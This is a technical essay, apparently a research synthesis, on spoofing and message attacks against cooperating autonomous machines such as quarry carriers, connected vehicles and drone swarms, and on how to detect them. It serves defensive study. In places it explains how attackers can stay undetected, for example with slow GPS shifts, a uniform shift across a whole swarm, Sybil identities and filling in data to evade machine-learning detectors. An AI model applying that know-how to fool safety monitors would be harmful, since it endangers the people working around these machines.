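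Monitoring can find attacks that stay within the limits. *Rejection of Smooth GPS Time Synchronization Attacks via Sparse Techniques* (Schmidt, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that tracks how fast a GPS receiver's clock error changes and how quickly that rate varies. Even a smooth attack leaves a brief spike when it begins. The method is for stationary receivers, so it would suit the quarry's master clock better than its carriers. *Benchmark for Non-reciprocal Attack Detection on Synchronization* (2025) offers a way to compare detectors of one-sided delay, but it is for high-precision links between fixed clocks.

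Lisova and colleagues point out that an attack may have to last through several rounds of synchronisation before it does damage, which gives a monitor time to react. However, the monitor also needs the correct time. Many machine-learning monitors group events into time windows, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* examines how clocks that disagree can change what they detect.

If a carrier stops relying on the time it receives, it can run on its own clock for a while. Suppose that clock drifts from the server's by 20 microseconds every second, a plausible figure for ordinary quartz. It would be off by a full 10-millisecond slot after about 8 minutes, but would take almost 2 hours and 47 minutes to reach the 200-millisecond error that misplaces a carrier by 2 metres. Temperature affects the drift, so a site would have to measure it in both cold and warm weather. A local clock works well against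 jamming, which the carrier detects at once. It gives no protection against a slow falsification that the carrier fails to detect, because the carrier keeps correcting its clock to match the false time.

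## How does an attack on one link endanger the whole system?

A false position or a wrong clock first endangers the carrier that uses it. It also endangers the rest of the quarry, because the carrier sends its data to other machines and they react to how it moves. An attack on one carrier can therefore cause a collision between two others.

### Hazards of one machine and hazards of the group

Lisova and colleagues took their hazard categories for the quarry from missile defence. Redmond (2007), in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, separated hazards that belong to a single system from emergent hazards, which exist only because several systems work together. Redmond uses "hazard" to mean a way an accident can happen. The quarry examples in the table are illustrations.

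| Class | How the harm arises | Quarry example |
|---|---|---|
| Single machine | One machine is dangerous whether or not it belongs to a group | A carrier's brakes fail on a slope |
| Reconfiguration | The group changes from one state to another | A carrier under remote control returns to the fleet server, which sends it off while a mechanic is beside it |
| Misunderstanding | The receiver interprets a message differently from what the sender meant | The loader gives a loading point in one coordinate system and the server reads it in another |
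| Integration: interface | An error passes over a data link | The loader's position arrives late and a carrier drives to where the loader used to be |
| Integration: proximity | One machine affects another without a data link | Dust from one carrier blinds the lidar of the next |
| Integration: resources | Machines need more of something than there is, or need the same part of it | Video for remote driving fills the radio channel and delays a stop command |

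Redmond calls misunderstandings "interoperability hazards" and considers the vast majority of hazards in systems of systems to be integration hazards. Most of the message attacks described earlier create interface hazards, while flooding creates a resource hazard.

Redmond also argues that linking systems creates no new kinds of accident, because an accident needs a release of energy and a data link adds no energy source. A carrier could always run someone over, but now a wrong message from the server can cause this, and an accident that was almost impossible for a machine working alone may become much more likely. The argument seems right for a single collision but is less convincing for an attack on the fleet server, which could set all eight carriers moving at once.

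Ul Muram and colleagues examined what would happen if the quarry's messages arrived late, were duplicated, went missing or reached the wrong machine. They found that people could be injured if a mission went to the wrong carrier or a wrong path led into an area where people work. They list manipulation of the link as a possible cause of a late position, but for a wrong mission they list only human error and a server that fails to detect it. Their remedy is an efficient networking protocol, which would also deliver forged missions.

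Hazards that arise when a system reconfigures are easy to overlook because each state may be safe on its own. At a mine in Western Australia, a trailer that provided radio coverage failed and two driverless trucks stopped, according to *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), a report from the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system was keeping the trucks out of the safety zones around those vehicles. Staff assumed the trucks themselves had lost contact and sent two operators to drive them away manually. When staff switched off the last of the vehicles that had lost contact, its zone disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns and drove forward just as the operators were about to board. One operator got into a truck's cab and took control, and the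 other moved out of the way.

At a Queensland coal mine, a communication failure stopped driverless trucks whose own links still worked. When communication returned and the trucks started again, one hit an excavator, as Mining Monthly's *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* reports. The excavator's operator had left the cab during the breakdown and could not move the boom away in time. Nobody attacked the mine, but a jammer could have interrupted the same radio coverage.

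A collision at another open-pit mine came close to being a misunderstanding hazard. A control room operator sent a driverless truck around a turning loop in the control system, but nobody had marked the loop's junction on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not expect the truck to turn and suffered minor injuries, according to WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*. The driver could have known about the turn because the cart had a display for following the truck's path. An attacker who altered the server's map could create the same mismatch between what the driverless machines follow and what drivers see.

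Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, points out that a system that has joined the group but is still idle usually exchanges credentials, which can already give an intruder a way in. Once the system cooperates and relies on data from others, every kind of emergent hazard is possible.

### How a false position enters the messages

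Because a carrier signs a falsified position as readily as a true one, the error reaches machines whose own receivers work perfectly.

Suppose carrier A is on a narrow stretch of track, and false satellite signals make it appear 30 metres further on, at a passing place. Traffic management concludes that the stretch is free and sends in carrier B from the other end. B's position is correct, A's message is genuine and the server has calculated correctly from the data it has, but the two carriers are now driving towards each other. (If the attack shifted both positions equally, the distance between them would still be right, which creates a different problem for detection.)

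In a June 2026 test, Jiménez and colleagues sent forged GPS signals to a commercial V2X vehicle unit, which sent its awareness messages to a roadside unit. In three runs, the forged signals described a drive along a road in Madrid at 90, 145 and 200 km/h. The roadside unit accepted the messages each time.

Comparing consecutive messages could have exposed the impossible accelerations, so these units, as the team had set them up, either lacked this basic check or did not act on its result. The test does not show whether a unit with such a check would accept a more careful forgery.

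The test used a single vehicle unit, and no other vehicle reacted to its messages, so it shows that false data can be transferred but not that this creates a danger on the road. The paper does not state whether the units signed their messages, but that matters little for this attack. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that V2X communication in general is unprotected against spoofing, but a test of one pair of devices is too narrow to support that conclusion. They plan to test a roadside unit that receives true and false messages from several vehicles at once, which would be closer to conditions in a quarry.

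Many aircraft in service broadcast their satellite position to controllers and to one another. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists corrupted broadcasts, wrong clocks and discarded text messages between controllers and pilots among the possible effects of interference. Interference with satellite reception can therefore disrupt data links that have not themselves been attacked.

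### How reactions spread the error

An error can also spread through true messages. If a false report makes carrier A brake hard, A's next message correctly reports that it is slowing down. Carrier B behind it then brakes too, and the carrier behind B may do the same. B has received no false message, so the quarry can detect the attack only at A, not by checking the signatures or plausibility of B's incoming data.

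The EASA bulletin describes a similar effect in aircraft. A false position can trigger a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and in some cases crews have responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with controllers. The climb may bring the aircraft closer to others, and warnings about other aircraft have lower priority than the false terrain warning.

Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, recorded such a chain in a traffic simulation in November 2026. Vehicles' reactions to the attacks changed the traffic, and the next messages described the changed traffic. Some earlier datasets added attacks to saved messages, so no vehicle could react to them.

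The simulation covered one hour and 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers. Another 150 adjusted their speed according to the messages they received. The team programmed 76 types of attack, called profiles, and sorted them into nine groups. They ran the same traffic eleven times: once without attacks, once with each group and once with all the groups together.

In the recorded chain, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Vehicle A reacted by starting to move, with a target speed of 1.16 metres per second, and correctly reported its movement in its next message. Vehicle B received that message about a second after the attacker's false report. It then set off from rest with a target speed of 2.79 metres per second, although its commands came from A's true messages.

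The deception made both vehicles start rather than brake, but the error spread in the same way. The speeds were low, and the team describes no collision in this sequence. The sequence shows that an indirect effect can occur, but not how often it does or how far it usually spreads. It also does not fit neatly into Redmond's scheme, in which an interface hazard passes on a failure or partial performance, because A's message to B contained neither. Axelsson similarly points out that many losses come from normal interactions rather than faults, so an engineer who traces only faulty outputs could miss this chain.

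### What the collision counts show

The collision counts are harder to interpret than the chain. The last column counts collisions in which at least one vehicle was following a command based on an attacked message.

| Attack group | Collisions | Linked to an attacked message |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66 | 0 |
| False speed and motion | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 76 | 7 |
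| False heading and turning | 75 | 0 |
| False position or disappearance | 74 | 1 |
| False vehicle size | 66 | 0 |
| All groups together | 66 | 7 |
| Flooding | 65 | 0 |
| False acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| Replay and old data | 61 | 0 |
| Attacks aimed at braking and junction warnings | 60 | 1 |

Only the effect of false speeds stands out clearly from chance variation. If collisions were independent chance events, a count of 66 would vary by about 8 (its square root) from one run to the next. Most of the other differences are about that size. Four attack groups had fewer collisions than the run without attacks, but Gaber and colleagues warn that a lower total is not evidence of better safety. They ran each case only once, with the same traffic and random settings, so they could not measure how much the counts vary by chance.

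The false speeds added 39 collisions, but only 17 of the collisions in that run were directly linked to an attacked message. The other 88 were still 22 more than the total without attacks. Some may have been indirect effects, like the reaction of vehicle B, but a single run is not enough to distinguish those from chance.

The combined run had no more collisions than the run without attacks, perhaps because fewer of its attackers falsified speed and motion, the most harmful kind of attack. The team distributed the 76 attack profiles as evenly as it could among the 374 attackers, and seven of the profiles falsify speed and motion, so only about 34 attackers would have used them. The combined run still had 859 encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, compared with 794 without attacks. Attackers sent about twice as many messages in the flooding group as in most other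 groups, but flooding did not increase collisions.

The team switched off message security in these runs. This makes little difference for attackers with valid keys, but it probably made false identities easier to use than in a system that limits certificates. It may also have made flooding look less harmful, because the receivers spent no time checking signatures.

The team also switched off a safety check that affects the collision counts much more. The traffic simulator normally keeps a car from driving faster than is safe behind the vehicle ahead, but this check was off while a car followed a command from the message software. In one recorded collision, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 metres per second (166 km/h). The car behind it accelerated and hit it about two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second. A car with a working radar that was allowed to brake on its own would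 probably have avoided this crash.

The counts therefore apply to cars that obey messages even when the road ahead is visibly blocked. Some of the 66 collisions without attacks may have the same cause, since cars in that run also followed message commands with the check off. The study is better evidence of how false information can spread than of how many crashes it would cause among cars with independent sensors.

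### Two checks that share a source

Two checks, like two receivers, back each other up reliably only if they fail independently. In the quarry, a carrier might check that its position is on its permitted track, while traffic management checks that the carriers are far enough apart. Suppose each check misses one in 1,000 dangerous position errors. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss the same error one time in a million.

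But both checks use the satellite position. An attacker can choose a false position that lies on the track and well away from the other carriers, and it will pass both. Suppose one dangerous error in 10,000 is an attack of this kind and the rest are ordinary faults. The chance that both checks miss an error is then

0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101

or about 101 in a million, which is a hundred times as high as before. Yet each check on its own now misses about 1.1 errors in 1,000 instead of 1. An engineer who tested the checks separately would hardly notice the difference.

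The share of attacks in this example is invented, and site operators cannot learn the real share from their fault records. During such an attack, both checks will almost certainly fail, however well they perform against ordinary faults.

It may not be obvious that two checks depend on the same source. For example, a check on the age of messages may use a clock set by the same satellite receiver that provides the position. The EASA bulletin advises airlines that if a system is out of order on a flight into an affected area, its backup should not depend on GNSS. It also advises manufacturers to assess what happens when interference affects several systems at once. A quarry operator could make a similar assessment by tracing every check back to the signal it depends on. Wheel sensors and lidar would count as independent of the satellite signal only if the navigation software did not correct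 their data with the satellite position.

### What can stop the spread

Many errors cause no harm, including most of the communication faults that Wu and colleagues first simulated. In a quarry, the best protection against errors spreading is probably onboard obstacle sensors combined with enough slack between machines.

Ul Muram and colleagues think a collision after a delayed message is especially likely for machines without obstacle detection. A carrier's lidar and cameras can prevent the collision if the danger is an object they can detect, the carrier has room to stop, and its software gives sensor readings priority over mission instructions.

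Speed largely decides whether there is room. The driverless truck in the water cart accident did detect the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. Suppose a loaded machine takes one second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

speed × 1 s + speed² / (2 × 2 m/s²)

The stopping distance is then about 42 metres at 40 km/h and 13 metres at 20 km/h. If a rock pile limits the view to 30 metres, the machine can stop for a stationary obstacle at the lower speed but not at the higher one. If another carrier is approaching, both need room to stop.

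Sensors also have blind spots. According to WorkSafe WA's report on the near miss, the trucks did not detect a person about to board. Dust or rock can block the view, and if a false position leads a carrier towards a steep edge, there may be nothing in front of it for an obstacle detector to find. The design proposed in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* compares reported positions with lidar, radar and the vehicle's own motion. When weather or buildings block the vehicle's sensors, the design sends every message containing a position for further examination, which is cautious but causes more false alarms.

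Even when a sensor prevents a collision, the carrier may brake or stop, and the others have to react. Whether the disturbance spreads depends on how loosely the machines are coupled, meaning how much slack there is before one machine's action affects the next. A carrier 100 metres behind another at 20 km/h needs 18 seconds to cover the gap. If the carrier in front stops for five seconds because of a false report, the one behind may not have to brake. The trucks in the convoy described earlier had much less slack, with a gap of only 0.6 seconds.

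Slack works best against a short, local disturbance. If the first carrier stays stopped, the next one has to stop too, and a queue forms. If someone falsifies satellite signals across the whole site, many carriers may go wrong at once, and the distance between them gives less protection.

Slack can also shrink without an attack. Axelsson warns that cost pressure can gradually reduce safety margins, and that a communication channel with ample capacity can become a bottleneck as more systems join. If the quarry's owner put sixteen carriers on the same tracks instead of eight, the average gap between them would halve, and the radio channel would have to carry about twice as many position reports.

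## Can the machines detect false information by checking one another?

More carriers on the same tracks leave less margin for error, but they can also check one another's positions. In the earlier example, carrier A is still on the narrow stretch but reports that it is at the passing place. Its own receiver may show nothing wrong, but carrier B's lidar detects a machine 30 metres from the position A reports. To hide the error, an attacker would have to deceive both carriers in consistent ways.

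Checking one another works well when only a minority of the machines have false information. It fails when the same error reaches all of them, which can happen when someone falsifies satellite signals across a whole site.

### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares a correctly signed message with something else the receiver can measure or calculate. The simplest check tests whether the reported movement is physically possible. If a carrier reports two positions 30 metres apart within one second, it would have to be moving at 108 km/h, so the server can reject the report without any other evidence. An attacker can pass this check by moving the false position slowly.

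The receiver can also use its own sensors, as PoseGuard does for shared perception. A radar or lidar can confirm that a vehicle is at the position it reports, but only if the vehicle is in view.

Neighbouring machines can detect some false position reports by comparing them with their own measurements, but they usually need a third machine to identify which report is false. Suppose carriers A and B report positions 60 metres apart, but B's lidar measures 30 metres between them. One report must be wrong, and the two carriers can't tell which. If carrier C measures a distance to B that fits B's report and a distance to A that contradicts A's, then A's report is probably the false one.

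A failed check does not prove an attack, because dust, a reflected signal or a late message can also make a check fail. This kind of checking is called misbehaviour detection, and it covers faulty senders as well as malicious ones. IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) reports that the French research institute and partners including Renault Ampere have shown plausibility and consistency checks working on a real car, which is a less demanding test than catching a determined attacker.

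### Outvoting a false report

Sometimes machines need to agree on a number, such as a common speed or the place of an obstacle. Suppose five carriers report how far along the track a fallen boulder lies:

99.8 m, 99.9 m, 100.1 m, 100.2 m, 140 m

The last report is false. The plain average is

(99.8 + 99.9 + 100.1 + 100.2 + 140) / 5 = 108 m

and a carrier that relied on it would plan to stop 8 metres too late. A trimmed average leaves out the highest and the lowest report:

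(99.9 + 100.1 + 100.2) / 3 ≈ 100.07 m

The attacker could keep its report from being trimmed by claiming 100.15 metres, but a false report between the honest ones can do hardly any damage.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a version for groups without a central server, in which each machine receives values only from its neighbours. The designer chooses a number F, the maximum number of compromised machines the group should tolerate. In each round, every machine discards up to F of its neighbours' values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F below its own, starting with the lowest. It then averages the rest with its own value. If no more than F machines are compromised, the uncompromised machines' values never leave the range in which they started. Without the discarding step, a single compromised machine can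 pull the whole group to any value by repeating that value.

Staying within a safe range does not guarantee agreement, which also depends on which machines receive each other's values. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight machines form two groups of four. Each machine receives values from the other three in its group and from two in the other group. Suppose the carriers at the rock face start with 100 metres, those at the crusher start with 104, and F is 2. Every carrier then discards the two values from the other group, so the groups never agree, even though all eight carriers are honest.

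This network is good enough by the older measure. Earlier work had shown that a group can tolerate F compromised machines if its connectivity, the number of machines one would have to remove to split it, is at least 2F + 1. Here, the connectivity and 2F + 1 are both 5. But the methods behind that result need information about the wider network, such as the separate routes a message can take, while trimming uses only what each machine receives directly.

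LeBlanc and colleagues proved the exact condition for trimming to work when the compromised machines send the same value to all their neighbours. Choose any two groups of machines that do not overlap. Then at least one of these statements must be true:

- every machine in one of the groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group
- at least F + 1 machines, counting both groups together, have that many neighbours outside their own group

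The two groups of four fail because no machine has the three outside neighbours it would need.

If all eight carriers can hear one another, the group can tolerate three compromised ones. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) gives the general limit for n machines as n/2, rounded up, minus one. Reaching that limit takes many direct links. The paper's results imply that nine machines can tolerate the maximum of four only if at least six of them are all linked directly to one another, which may be hard to arrange among rock walls. Testing the condition becomes impractical as a network grows, but a computer could try every grouping of eight carriers in a moment.

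A compromised machine that sends different information to different neighbours is harder to outvote, and Lee and Panagou give a stricter condition that is sufficient for that case. Individually addressed messages allow this attack, but broadcast radio makes it difficult because every neighbour receives the same message.

The weakest part of the scheme is F, because nobody can know in advance how many machines an attacker will compromise. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* that a poor estimate can worsen the result or prevent agreement altogether. If the attacker also changed the 99.8-metre report to 140, removing the highest and lowest reports would give about 113 metres, worse than the plain average with one false report. In the quarry, a weakness shared by all eight carriers could make any choice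 of F too small.

### One attacker with many identities

An attacker who can invent machines doesn't need to compromise a second one. F counts identities, so a Sybil attack can exceed the limit with a single radio. Suppose the four honest reports of the boulder stay the same and the attacker reports 140 metres under three names. Trimming one report from each end leaves

(99.9 + 100.1 + 100.2 + 140 + 140) / 5 ≈ 116 m

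Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) state in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* that once malicious machines number more than half the network's connectivity, they can move the agreed value anywhere, unless the honest machines have other evidence about which machines to trust.

The quarry's server has such evidence in its list of eight carriers. On an open road there is no list, but the radio signal itself can help. Signals from one transmitter arrive with nearly the same pattern of directions and strengths, whatever name the sender puts on them. A receiver can turn this into a score between 0 and 1 for each message, where a score above one half suggests a genuine separate machine. It then adds up the differences from one half. Scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 give

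0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

and the receiver accepts the sender as long as the total is not negative. A single score is unreliable, but errors tend to cancel out over many messages.

Yemini and colleagues proved that if such scores are right on average, the honest machines can agree even when there are more malicious ones than the old limit allowed. The robots in *Crowd Vetting* (2020) also share their provisional judgements. Each robot accepts a neighbour only if most of the robots it already trusts, among those that can also hear that neighbour, accept it too.

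Checking takes time, and a real convoy with 0.6 seconds between trucks could not wait long for certainty. In the method of Yemini and colleagues, the machines collect scores for a while before they begin to combine values, and a longer wait means a smaller error. Ballotta and colleagues let the machines start at once. Each machine gives a large weight to its own starting value and lowers that weight as the scores accumulate. Lowering it quickly brings agreement sooner but makes it less accurate. Ballotta and colleagues tested this method in simulated convoys with false vehicles.

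The method also assumes that a sender can't influence its own score. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) explains that some of the proofs require successive scores to be independent, and that an attacker who decides when to cheat based on what has happened so far can break that assumption. Comparing transmitters also wouldn't expose a compromised carrier that uses only its own identity, because it is a separate machine.

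### What detectors achieve on test data

Most published results on misbehaviour detection between road vehicles come from simulated message logs called VeReMi. VeReMi's *Datasets* lists three main releases, from 2018, 2020 and 2026. Researchers can compare the messages each vehicle received with a record of which vehicles were attacking. Before the first release, each team tested its detector in its own simulation, so the results were hard to compare.

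Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested two detectors on VeReMi data. One learns by trial and error and bases its decisions on a sequence of messages. The other, XGBoost, is a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The table gives their F-scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A perfect detector scores 1. For the missing-data columns, they deleted 20% of the values at random.

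| Attack | Trial-and-error detector, complete data | Same, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete data | Same, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same false position repeated | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| True position plus a fixed shift | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random positions | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speeds | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

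With complete data, both detectors did worst on delayed messages, probably because every value in such a message is true. Random speeds were easiest to detect, since real vehicles don't change speed that way. Sedar and Kalalas conclude that the trial-and-error detector consistently did better when data were missing. That holds for most of their results, but XGBoost did slightly better in two rows of the table.

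Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) produced the newest logs, described in *VeReMi NextGen*, by simulating traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers and 15 types of attack. They took the training and test data from different parts of the city, so a detector can't succeed by memorising the roads. They report that attacks in these logs are harder to detect than those in the 2020 release, which suggests that some earlier scores overstated how well detectors work.

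Attackers are also far more common in the logs than they probably are on real roads. They make up 20% of vehicles in the 2026 release, and *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) gives 30% for the VeReMi data it used. Suppose a detector catches 95% of false messages and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If 3,000 of 10,000 messages are false, it raises 2,850 correct alarms and 140 false ones, for an F-score of about 0.95. If only one in 10,000 is false, it raises about one correct alarm and 200 false ones, and the F-score drops to about 0.01. In the quarry, eight carriers each sending one true message a second would set off 576 false alarms an hour.

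### Attackers who adapt

Hermann and colleagues added the attacks to their logs after the simulation had finished. This makes new attacks easy to add, but the attacks cannot change when the detector catches them.

Sedar and Kalalas tested a more cunning attacker, who replaced missing values in the data with false ones chosen to look ordinary. The attacker needed to know the averages and spreads of normal traffic data but didn't need access to the detector's inner workings. The underlying attack used random speeds, which both detectors had previously caught almost perfectly. With the missing values filled in, the attacker got past the trial-and-error detector in 58% to 78% of attempts. The detector's overall accuracy was still between 0.88 and 0.93, so someone who looked only at that figure would have thought it was working well.

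This attack succeeded much less often against XGBoost, at rates from below 1% to 35%. But when the attacker suppressed some values in complete data, XGBoost's F-score fell from 0.98 to 0.83 because it flagged many harmless messages, while the other detector's fell only from 1.00 to 0.93. So neither detector is safer in general, and an attacker who knew which one a site used could choose the attack that works better against it.

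Other researchers consider attackers who prepare further in advance. The attacker in *VehiGAN* disguises false data so that a learned detector accepts it. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) covers attacks on training, in which some of the vehicles that jointly train a detector contribute misleading examples. These examples have correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose them.

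Wehmer and Baumgart (2021), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection*, argue that counting correctly classified messages is a poor measure of a detector's real-world effect, and that researchers should measure what the attack physically achieves. A detector that misses one message in 100 may be excellent or useless, depending on whether the missed message makes a truck brake. In the 2026 logs, messages with deviations below a set threshold are labelled "legitimate", so a detector's score doesn't fall if it ignores a small shift. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a patient attacker would use exactly such shifts. *VeReMi* (2018), which introduced the first dataset, cautions that no dataset can completely replace a detailed analysis of a detector.

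### A shift that distances cannot reveal

Some attacks would defeat even a perfect comparison between machines. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, examined a common defence for groups of drones. Each drone reports the position it gets from satellite signals, and the drones measure the distances between them by a separate radio method. If one drone's position is false, the distances calculated from the reported positions disagree with the measured ones.

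Now suppose an attacker shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount s, in the same direction. For any two drones i and j, leaving aside measurement noise,

reported position of i = true position of i + s

reported position of j = true position of j + s

Subtracting the second line from the first removes s:

reported i − reported j = true i − true j

The reported distances therefore still match the measured ones. A check that uses only differences and distances gets the same numbers with or without the attack, so neither a better algorithm nor more drones can help. Voting doesn't help either, because no drone falsifies its reports and all the reports agree. In the quarry, a falsified correction from the reference station would shift the whole fleet in the same way.

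Park and Yoo tested a published method that checks whether the reported positions and measured distances could all be true together. It flagged 1 of 60 attacked runs (1.7%). They had set the alarm to go off in 5% of runs without an attack, so the method did no better than chance.

Park and Yoo cite a formal analysis showing that a single coordinated transmitter can shift the positions of up to nine receivers without changing the shape of the group, which would be enough for the quarry's eight carriers. Larger groups would need several transmitters. In an earlier hardware experiment by another team, the distances between receivers were wrong by an average of 0.97 metres at about 1,000 metres from the reference point. Park and Yoo scaled that error to a few millimetres for drones 5 metres apart, and the distance check did not detect it. The check began to respond only when they made the error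 about 500 times as large.

### References outside the group

To detect a common shift, the group needs at least one position that does not come from the satellites. Park and Yoo call this an anchor. It could come from a fixed radio beacon or a landmark that a camera recognises.

An outside reference has errors of its own, and they limit how slow a shift it can reveal. Suppose the reference drifts by up to γ centimetres per second. Over a run of length T, drift alone can cause a disagreement of γT, so the alarm has to ignore anything up to that size. If an attack of speed v starts at time t and the reference happens to drift in the same direction, the disagreement at the end is only

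v(T − t) − γT

To set off the alarm, this must exceed γT, which means

v > 2γ / (1 − t/T)

In the simulations, the attack started a quarter of the way through the run, so the formula gives 2.67γ. The measured limit was about

2.66γ + 1.3 cm/s

The extra 1.3 cm/s is consistent with random noise in the reference. For γ = 1 cm/s, the limit is

2.66 × 1 + 1.3 = 3.96 cm/s

A slower shift would probably escape detection. At just under 4 cm/s, it would put the group about 2.4 metres off by the end of the 60-second simulated attack. A carrier with a two-metre margin would use it up after about 50 seconds. Even if the reference did not drift, the detection limit would still be 1.3 cm/s.

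The figures apply to one detector, one noise level, one timing and an attacker who shifts the positions at a constant speed. The fit is based on five drift rates. An attack that started slowly and then sped up took 33.4 seconds to detect instead of 5.9.

Outside references can also restore the true positions. The measured distances between drones fix the shape of the group but not its location. One trusted reference is enough to reveal that all the reported positions have shifted together, but placing the shape correctly takes three that do not lie on a line. With only two, the shape could still be a mirror image of the true one, flipped across the line between them. Once the shape is in place, the software can calculate the position of every drone, including those with no reference of their own.

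Park and Yoo tried this with eight simulated drones running real autopilot software, four of which had an outside reference. The false signals moved the group about 10.1 metres off course, and the autopilots' built-in alarms did not go off in any of the 20 runs. The method recovered the positions of the other four drones with a median error of 0.39 metres. In five further runs, the references came from simulated camera images of landmarks, and the error was 7.1 centimetres when the drift was 3.2 metres. The camera was accurate up to about 4 metres from its intended position. Beyond that, landmarks left its view and the error rose sharply.

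The method fails when the references go wrong together. In one test, the detection rate fell from 1.0 to 0.17 at a joint failure rate of 10%. Deliberate corruption was less harmful as long as most references remained uncompromised. The recovery error was 0.31 metres with a quarter of them compromised and 2.27 metres with half compromised. The problem of F arises with the beacons, as it did with the carriers. References of different kinds are therefore more useful than several of the same kind. Adding one of a different kind let the software distinguish an attack from a faulty reference in all 40 trials of each case.

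A drone can also detect a common shift without any outside reference, by comparing its satellite position with data from its inertial sensors. Park and Yoo built such a monitor and ran it on recorded data. It detected all 20 attacked runs at each shift speed from 2 to 20 cm/s, but only 1 in 10 at 0.5 cm/s, and it raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. Such a monitor can flag false positions but can't supply the correct ones.

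Park and Yoo ran all of these tests in simulation, without transmitting satellite signals or flying drones. They also assumed that the attacker could not falsify the measured distances or the messages that carried them. Unlike their proof, the recovery figures depend on these simulations.

Tests with real signals provide some evidence for a simpler use of outside references. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, recorded data on ordinary Android phones during real attacks at Jammertest 2024. Their software compared the satellite position with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks and with data from the phone's motion sensors. At a low rate of false alarms, it detected up to three times as many attacks as the comparison methods, and it also calculated a replacement position. Liu and Papadimitratos assumed that the attacker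 might block the other networks but would not falsify them. Network positions also usually fluctuate more than satellite ones, so the approach may be too coarse for a narrow track.

A quarry already has some outside references. The sensor at the loading zone registers a carrier at a known place, and so does a charger when the carrier connects. The site's reference station doesn't move, so if false signals reach it too, its calculated position will change when it shouldn't. None of these helps a carrier halfway along the track when the attacker's signals miss the station. The owner would need to put beacons or landmarks along the track, starting with the narrow stretches where an error of two metres would be most dangerous.

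## What should the machines do when a link can no longer be trusted?

If a carrier halfway between two beacons detects that its position estimate is wrong, it has to react within about a second, usually without knowing the cause. The usual response is to enter a safe state, in which a machine should pose no unacceptable risk. For a quarry carrier, this means standing still with the parking brake on. Engineers call the equivalent for road vehicles a minimal risk condition, and the driving that leads to it a minimal risk manoeuvre.

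Stopping is not safe everywhere. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle carries it out without assessing its surroundings. For example, a carrier that stops just past a blind bend may be in more danger than one that drives on for another 50 metres.

### Why a group cannot simply stop

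A carrier that stops on a narrow stretch blocks the route for the other seven, and perhaps for an ambulance. If all eight lose their positions at once, each stops wherever it is. In *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues (2021) warn that the risk increases when several vehicles stop this way at similar times in the same area. They propose that roadside equipment tell vehicles by radio where they can stop safely. That works only while the vehicles can trust the radio link, so a quarry would have to store the stopping places in each carrier beforehand.

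A truck in a close convoy cannot simply brake, because the truck behind may hit it. A fixed-wing drone falls if it stops moving, and a drone that can hover needs a position reference to keep from drifting in the wind. Flying home doesn't help if the drone navigates by the falsified satellite position. Landing at once avoids that problem, but there may be people below. Drones in formation also need a way to stay apart as they descend, such as a separate height for each, measured by air pressure.

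### Two accidental stoppages

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, according to a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Caixin Global (2026) put the local fleet at more than 1,000. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who was stuck on an elevated road and whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. No injuries were reported, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped taxis.

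The police blamed a system failure, and nobody has reported an attack. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that the cars lost contact with the cloud server and made their minimal-risk stop on the spot. That explanation fits the in-car message about a "network issue", but Baidu had not published the cause by early September. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University quoted by Wang, said the cars should ideally have pulled over. The passenger's car apparently could have done so, because it left the main carriageway once the in-car emergency call system responded.

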